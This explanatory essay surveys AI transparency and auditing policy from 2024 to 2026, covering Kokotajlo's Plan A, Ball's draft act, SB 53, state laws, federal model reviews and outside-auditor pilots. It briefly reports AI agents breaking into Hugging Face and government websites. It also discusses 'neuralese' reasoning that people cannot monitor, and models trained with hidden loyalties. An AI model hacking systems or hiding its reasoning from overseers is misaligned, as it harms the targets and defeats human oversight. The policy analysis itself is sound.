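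The authors prefer to publish because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Officials who cannot share what they know have to get their technical advice from the company they are regulating. If everything is public, academics and rival companies can tell officials when the company is wrong. Publishing also makes it much harder for a company or a government to train a hidden political agenda into a model that millions of people use.

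They also expect publication to weaken the race. Many researchers want AIs to keep reasoning in readable English because people can monitor it. But every company has a reason to develop "neuralese", reasoning that people cannot read, in case a competitor does so first. Developing it would be worth much less if competitors could see and copy the work straight away. A commenter on *AI 2040* thought this argument neglected the advantage of moving first. That seems right, since a rival that knows the method still needs time and chips to train a model, but the advantage would be smaller than it is now.

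### Rivals, safety theater and politics

The obvious drawback is that secret projects would get most of the new algorithms without doing the research. The plan's hypothetical example is a project that the Chinese government builds under a hydroelectric power station with smuggled chips. Kokotajlo defended the plan that July in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He argued that if such a small project could reach superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could probably do it in a few months with their far larger supply of chips. He concluded that anyone who is afraid of secret projects should be even more afraid of the current race.

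This is a good argument for making a deal, but it does not show that the deal should include publishing the algorithms. Algorithmic security would come with the same deal and leak about a fifth as much. The authors' better argument is that their plan also slows the discovery of new algorithms. Most progress would come from larger training runs, which a secret project could not copy. Even so, they disagreed about secret projects while writing the plan and admitted in *Additional research for Plan A* that they were still quite uncertain.

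A critic in a forum discussion of *AI 2040* wanted nearly the opposite policy, with security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge. The critic expected someone to discover an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. One of the plan's authors replied that such restrictions would have some benefits but would probably make the public worse at judging AI risks. The disagreement depends on how heavily AI progress relies on huge numbers of chips. If the critic is right about modest hardware, watching the big data centers will not be enough, and publishing the algorithm would be an irreversible disaster.

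Transparency could also encourage companies to do safety research for show. The authors concede that a company might avoid testing its models for misbehavior if it could not hide embarrassing results. This is less of a problem under filtered transparency, because only auditors and other companies would see the results. But under total research transparency, outsiders could buy computing time and run the tests themselves.

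Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect opposition from the leading companies, which would lose their main advantage, and from much of the US executive branch. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that expecting companies to publish voluntarily was unrealistic, but that governments could force them to. He and his co-authors put the chance of something like Plan A at 5% to 20%, and he thought total research transparency was probably its least likely part. On Lawfare's podcast in August, the host noted that the estimate for Plan A had risen from 15% to 18% after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

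### Settling for auditors

When Plan A appeared, Cotra had just spent months trying to get information out of AI companies for METR. Cotra (2026) writes in *Total research transparency would be nice* that METR had to justify every question by its connection to misalignment. It could ask whether models reasoned in neuralese, which all four companies denied, but it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, so it had little chance of discovering a danger that nobody had thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months only a few people at METR could discuss them, and when a wider group was allowed to, it raised many considerations that were new to METR.

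Cotra thought the most likely outcome was more limited transparency, with third-party auditors, because total transparency would wipe out very valuable intellectual property and much of the United States' lead over China. But she warned that anything less than total transparency would make it harder to know whether to trust the AIs. Her warning is fairly strong testimony because auditing is her job, which gave her good reason to call auditing good enough.

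Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought more conventional auditing would probably be enough. He told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy to have independent auditors who could verify a company's answers, but that he trusted them less than he trusted the public, because a company might corrupt or fool them, or wait until they left. Government auditors would also not help if a president secretly ordered a company to make its AIs loyal to him.

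Kokotajlo now wishes that Plan A had begun with domestic regulation. He thinks China would take an American offer more seriously if the United States had already restrained its own companies. His near-term list still includes published model specifications, whistleblower protections, and a limit on how much computing power companies use for research. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic who disliked much of the plan praised another item, a limit on how far internal models can get ahead of publicly available ones.

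The TIME article left companies' methods secret, but the long-term proposal would reveal them. Ball had feared that revealing methods would help rival countries and weaken the incentive to do the research. Kokotajlo now accepts the first effect as a drawback and wants the second, because companies with less to gain from new algorithms have less reason to race. A single company could have adopted the TIME measures on its own, but no company could sensibly adopt total research transparency alone, since it would give its work to every competitor and get nothing back.

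## Ball since 2025: disclosure by statute and checks by outside auditors

Ball kept to the milder aims of the TIME article and tried to write them into law. He also worked on how outsiders could check what a company published, a question the article had left open.

On the podcast in 2024, Ball had only hoped that the private sector would develop independent auditors. By 2025 he was proposing that the law encourage them. A developer could volunteer for oversight by a private body, which would confirm that the developer met a higher standard of care than usual. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users did with its models. The government would authorise and supervise these bodies, which would compete on things like cost and technical approach.

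In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht agreed with this vision where AI develops in an open market, but saw limits for transformative systems and for projects that governments treat as a security matter. Protection from lawsuits over users is also worth little to a company without users, so a company building superintelligence in private, which is what Ball and Kokotajlo feared most, would have the least reason to sign up.

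### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball's next proposal did cover such companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) asked what should bring a developer under regulation. SB 1047 had used the amount of computing power used to train a model, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. OpenAI's o1 model, released around the time of the veto, showed why that threshold would become less useful over time. It performed better because it spent longer thinking before it answered. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and math but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

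The two men suggested looking at the company's spending instead. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators can understand a budget more easily than a training method. Ball has also pointed out that research spending is tax-deductible, so companies track it carefully and, if anything, have a reason to overstate it.

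A spending rule can cover a company before it releases anything, because the company has to spend the money first. A rule about uses applies only once somebody uses the model. A rule about models applies only to those that fit a legal definition, and dangerous properties may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan gave the example of a developer that quietly uses an internal model to make money on the financial markets. The danger would depend partly on the model, but also on the developer's staff, strategies and other systems. A foreign government might also steal an important algorithm, and that problem would not be about a model.

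They also warned that if a law applied only to models with dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties. The first measure in the TIME article has the same problem, because a company has to report a capability only when the company first observes it, and a company that never runs the test has nothing to report.

By the time the paper came out in July 2025, Ball was working at the White House. He spent five months there and was the main staff writer of the administration's AI Action Plan, according to 80,000 Hours. He then became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

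### Ball's draft act

After leaving government, Ball announced a bill of his own in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. The full text is in Ball (2025), *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. The bill would require any company that had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research over the previous 36 months to publish a safety framework. In the framework, the company would have to name its capability thresholds, say when it would stop training a model, cover the risks of internal use, and give a schedule for publishing high-level assessments of those risks.

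Ball's example was Safe Superintelligence, which spends heavily on research and plans to release no product until it reaches superintelligence. He thought the public obviously had an interest in knowing how the company was handling the risks, but he saw no point in making it publish a model specification for a product nobody could use. Character.AI, which makes popular companion chatbots, is roughly the opposite case. It has many users but probably spends too little on research to need a safety framework.

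The bill would require developers to publish a model specification if they averaged at least 25 million monthly users in the United States and minors might foreseeably use their products. Developers of language models made for children would have to publish one regardless of how many users they had.

The spending rule is slower to take effect than it looks. Suppose a new company passes $1 billion in January 2027, and its audited accounts for that year come out in March 2028. It then has 120 days to publish a framework, so the public might not see one until July 2028, eighteen months after the company passed the threshold. The intelligence explosion in AI 2027 takes less time than that. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would have applied sooner, because it counted planned spending. The delay matters less for today's leading companies, which would have had 180 days after the bill became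 law.

The bill keeps one of the four TIME measures mostly intact, weakens two, and drops the fourth. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed shortly before Ball published his draft, has nearly the opposite gaps.

| Measure in the TIME article | Ball's draft act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Report new capabilities | The company sets its own deadline for telling someone outside | No separate notice, though officials receive reports of serious incidents |
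| Publish model specifications | Yes, for widely used models and models made for children | No |
| Publish safety cases | A general framework, but no argument for each model | A general framework and a report on each released model, while officials receive summaries about internal use |
| Protect whistleblowers | No | Yes, for some employees |

Under Ball's bill, a model's first crossing of one of the company's danger thresholds counts as a "critical safety incident." In its framework, the company must promise to report such incidents to an outside party within a set time, but it chooses the time and the recipient. It could promise to tell only a federal agency, within 90 days, without informing the public.

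The model specification would have to set out which instructions take priority, list the rules that no user can override, and include every earlier version with the reasons for each change. This would help with Kokotajlo's worry about hidden agendas. However, the bill's list of contents leaves out the "system instructions" that Ball's post includes, so a company could probably comply without publishing its system prompts. Companies could also redact trade secrets if they explained why and kept an unredacted copy for five years.

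The lack of whistleblower protection is the strangest part of Ball's bill, since he had counted on employees to enforce the other measures. The bill relies on the Federal Trade Commission instead. The commission could easily see that a company had not published a framework, but it would probably need an employee to report that a company was ignoring its framework.

Ball credited the researcher Nathan Lambert with the idea of using model specifications in policy. He based the bill's model specification requirement partly on an executive order about "woke AI" that he had helped draft. He based the safety requirement on SB 53. His post about the bill doesn't mention the TIME article.

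### What the state laws require

According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill more than fifty people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The plan must also cover outside evaluations and the developer's internal use of its models, as Out of Control's *More on SB 53* explains.

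Officials receive more specific information about internal models than the public does. The statute requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. It exempts these summaries from public-records requests. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, the most urgent within 24 hours, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. If a company built a dangerous internal model, a few state officials might find out within months, while the public would see only the general plan.

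SB 53's whistleblower section covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They can report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the relevant authority. The section doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR. Tomek Korbak said OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, so the section might not have helped him.

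SB 53 also has a gap that Ball's bill would have filled. The law counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue is above $500 million, so Safe Superintelligence, which sells nothing, would not have to publish a framework however much it spent. The legislature had raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to satisfy SB 53's opponents, and for the same reason it had dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

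Losing the audits was a serious concession. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quoted California's own expert report on frontier AI, which had warned that transparency alone was insufficient. The report cited the example of tobacco companies, which had distorted what the public knew about their products.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires safety frameworks. It has no whistleblower protection, according to CSIS's comparison of frontier AI rules, *Toward a Federal Framework*. Illinois went further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires independent auditors to check every year whether developers are following their own safety plans. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).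 The law firm Akerman compared the act to securities law because the state makes companies disclose their plans but does not decide which models are good or bad.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which Ball advised on, credits SB 53 with inspiring the frameworks in New York and Illinois. That is evidence that California influenced other states, but not that the TIME article had any influence.

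Congress has moved more slowly. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would ban retaliation against employees who report AI dangers or violations to federal officials or Congress. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argued that the OpenAI firings showed the danger of self-regulation. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act, which Ball considered the closest yet to what he wanted.

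### Should federal law replace state law?

In exchange for the companies' disclosures, Ball's draft act would bar states for three years from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mental health or disclosure. States could still regulate how people used AI, for instance by keeping it out of schools, and their ordinary consumer protection and civil rights laws would still apply. The federal disclosure rules would stay in force after the three years.

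Ball thought the number of state laws would distract developers and limit the technology, even if the laws did not conflict. He also thought legislators were taking out their frustration over social media on AI. He believed the country had not yet decided what it wanted from AI, so he asked politicians to hold back for a few years and let courts deal with actual harms under the common law, which judges develop case by case. Ball said he had changed his mind on this, since his private governance plan would have protected developers from some lawsuits over such harms.

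Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, objected that preemption works best where people clearly agree on the right rules, and that there is no such agreement about AI. Ball conceded much of this in his post, agreeing that Congress can hardly choose which state laws to block before it has settled on its own policy, but he replied that the uncertainty was a reason to stop states from regulating too early.

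Bullock's objection seems stronger after 2026. If Congress had passed Ball's bill at the end of 2025, its bar on state laws would have lasted until the end of 2028. The bar covers requirements to disclose safety assessments, so it would probably have suspended much of SB 53, and it might have stopped Illinois from requiring audits. By June 2026 Ball himself wanted to turn the state framework laws into federal law and add auditors. States had tried parts of that plan while Congress was still discussing drafts.

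### Federal testing in secret

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to advanced models for review up to 30 days before release, according to Mintz's *AI: The Washington Report* (2026). But within the month the administration had imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from the public, and had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, noted that the order disclaimed any licensing requirement but concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice.

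Ball had predicted this when Trump signed the order. On June 26 he published 35 thoughts on the situation, which also appeared as the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). He complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. He thought the risks were real, but he warned that the policy would break the AI industry within three to six months, because companies earn back the cost of a frontier model in its first few months on sale, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*. The government lifted the controls on Fable within a week, Kahn reported in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (2026), so the policy did not last long enough to test Ball's warning.

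The order also lets "trusted partners" that run critical infrastructure use the most advanced models, but FAS, a science policy group, found no public criteria for becoming one. In November The Information reported that the administration still would not release information about how its AI testing framework worked (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

This partly resembles what Ball and Kokotajlo had feared in 2024, when they worried that companies and a few officials would hide the existence of a powerful model. In June everyone knew that Fable and GPT-5.6 existed, but the public could not see how officials decided who got to use them. Ball's worry about power fits better. In 2024 he had feared that only the CIA and a few rich companies would have superintelligence, and in June 2026 the government was choosing about 100 companies to have access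 to the best model. Ball argued that such a group would mostly consist of those who were already powerful.

The review also does little about internal models. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access* that it slows releases but not the work inside companies. If a review takes two months, the company's own staff have the model largely to themselves for two months longer. A review before release also comes too late to prevent accidents during development. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, pointed out that the models behind that summer's attacks on Hugging Face and government websites had not been released.

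### Auditors, and Ball's new employer

In the June essay, Ball instead proposed leaving the reviewing to private auditors. The government would certify them, much as it licenses accountants, and they would check each company against its own safety framework. They would also examine how the company governed its use of AI to build better AI, so they would be inside the company during the period that Kokotajlo worries about most.

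Ball now works for OpenAI, which would have to comply with the disclosure requirements in his draft act and undergo the audits he proposed. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, a week before the essay came out, that OpenAI had hired him to lead a new policy team. Ball said the essay gave his own views and not the company's. He had supported private auditors since 2024, so OpenAI did not give him the idea. But in the essay he also asked the government to stop holding back releases, which would help his employer. OpenAI has since endorsed mandatory outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

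The plan's main weakness is that a company with a lax framework can pass an honest audit. Ball expected frameworks to converge as people gained experience. A reader of Hyperdimensional asked what auditors should do in the meantime, and suggested that they look for profitable options the company had turned down for safety reasons. A company that merely meets its own standard has no record of such decisions. The reader admitted that companies could game this test too.

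Auditors may also be hard to find. Paul Roetzer, who runs SmarterX, guessed that the United States has at most about 500 top AI researchers, and wondered who would audit a frontier company when they could work for one. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) doubted that such auditors would be truly independent.

OpenAI announced its first attempt, a pilot, on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI set rules on conflicts of interest and on when the groups could publish. Altman had promised outsiders the same access as employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. The field is small enough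 that Ball had advised one of the four groups, METR, before he joined OpenAI, according to his *Biography*.

On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitments are voluntary. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.
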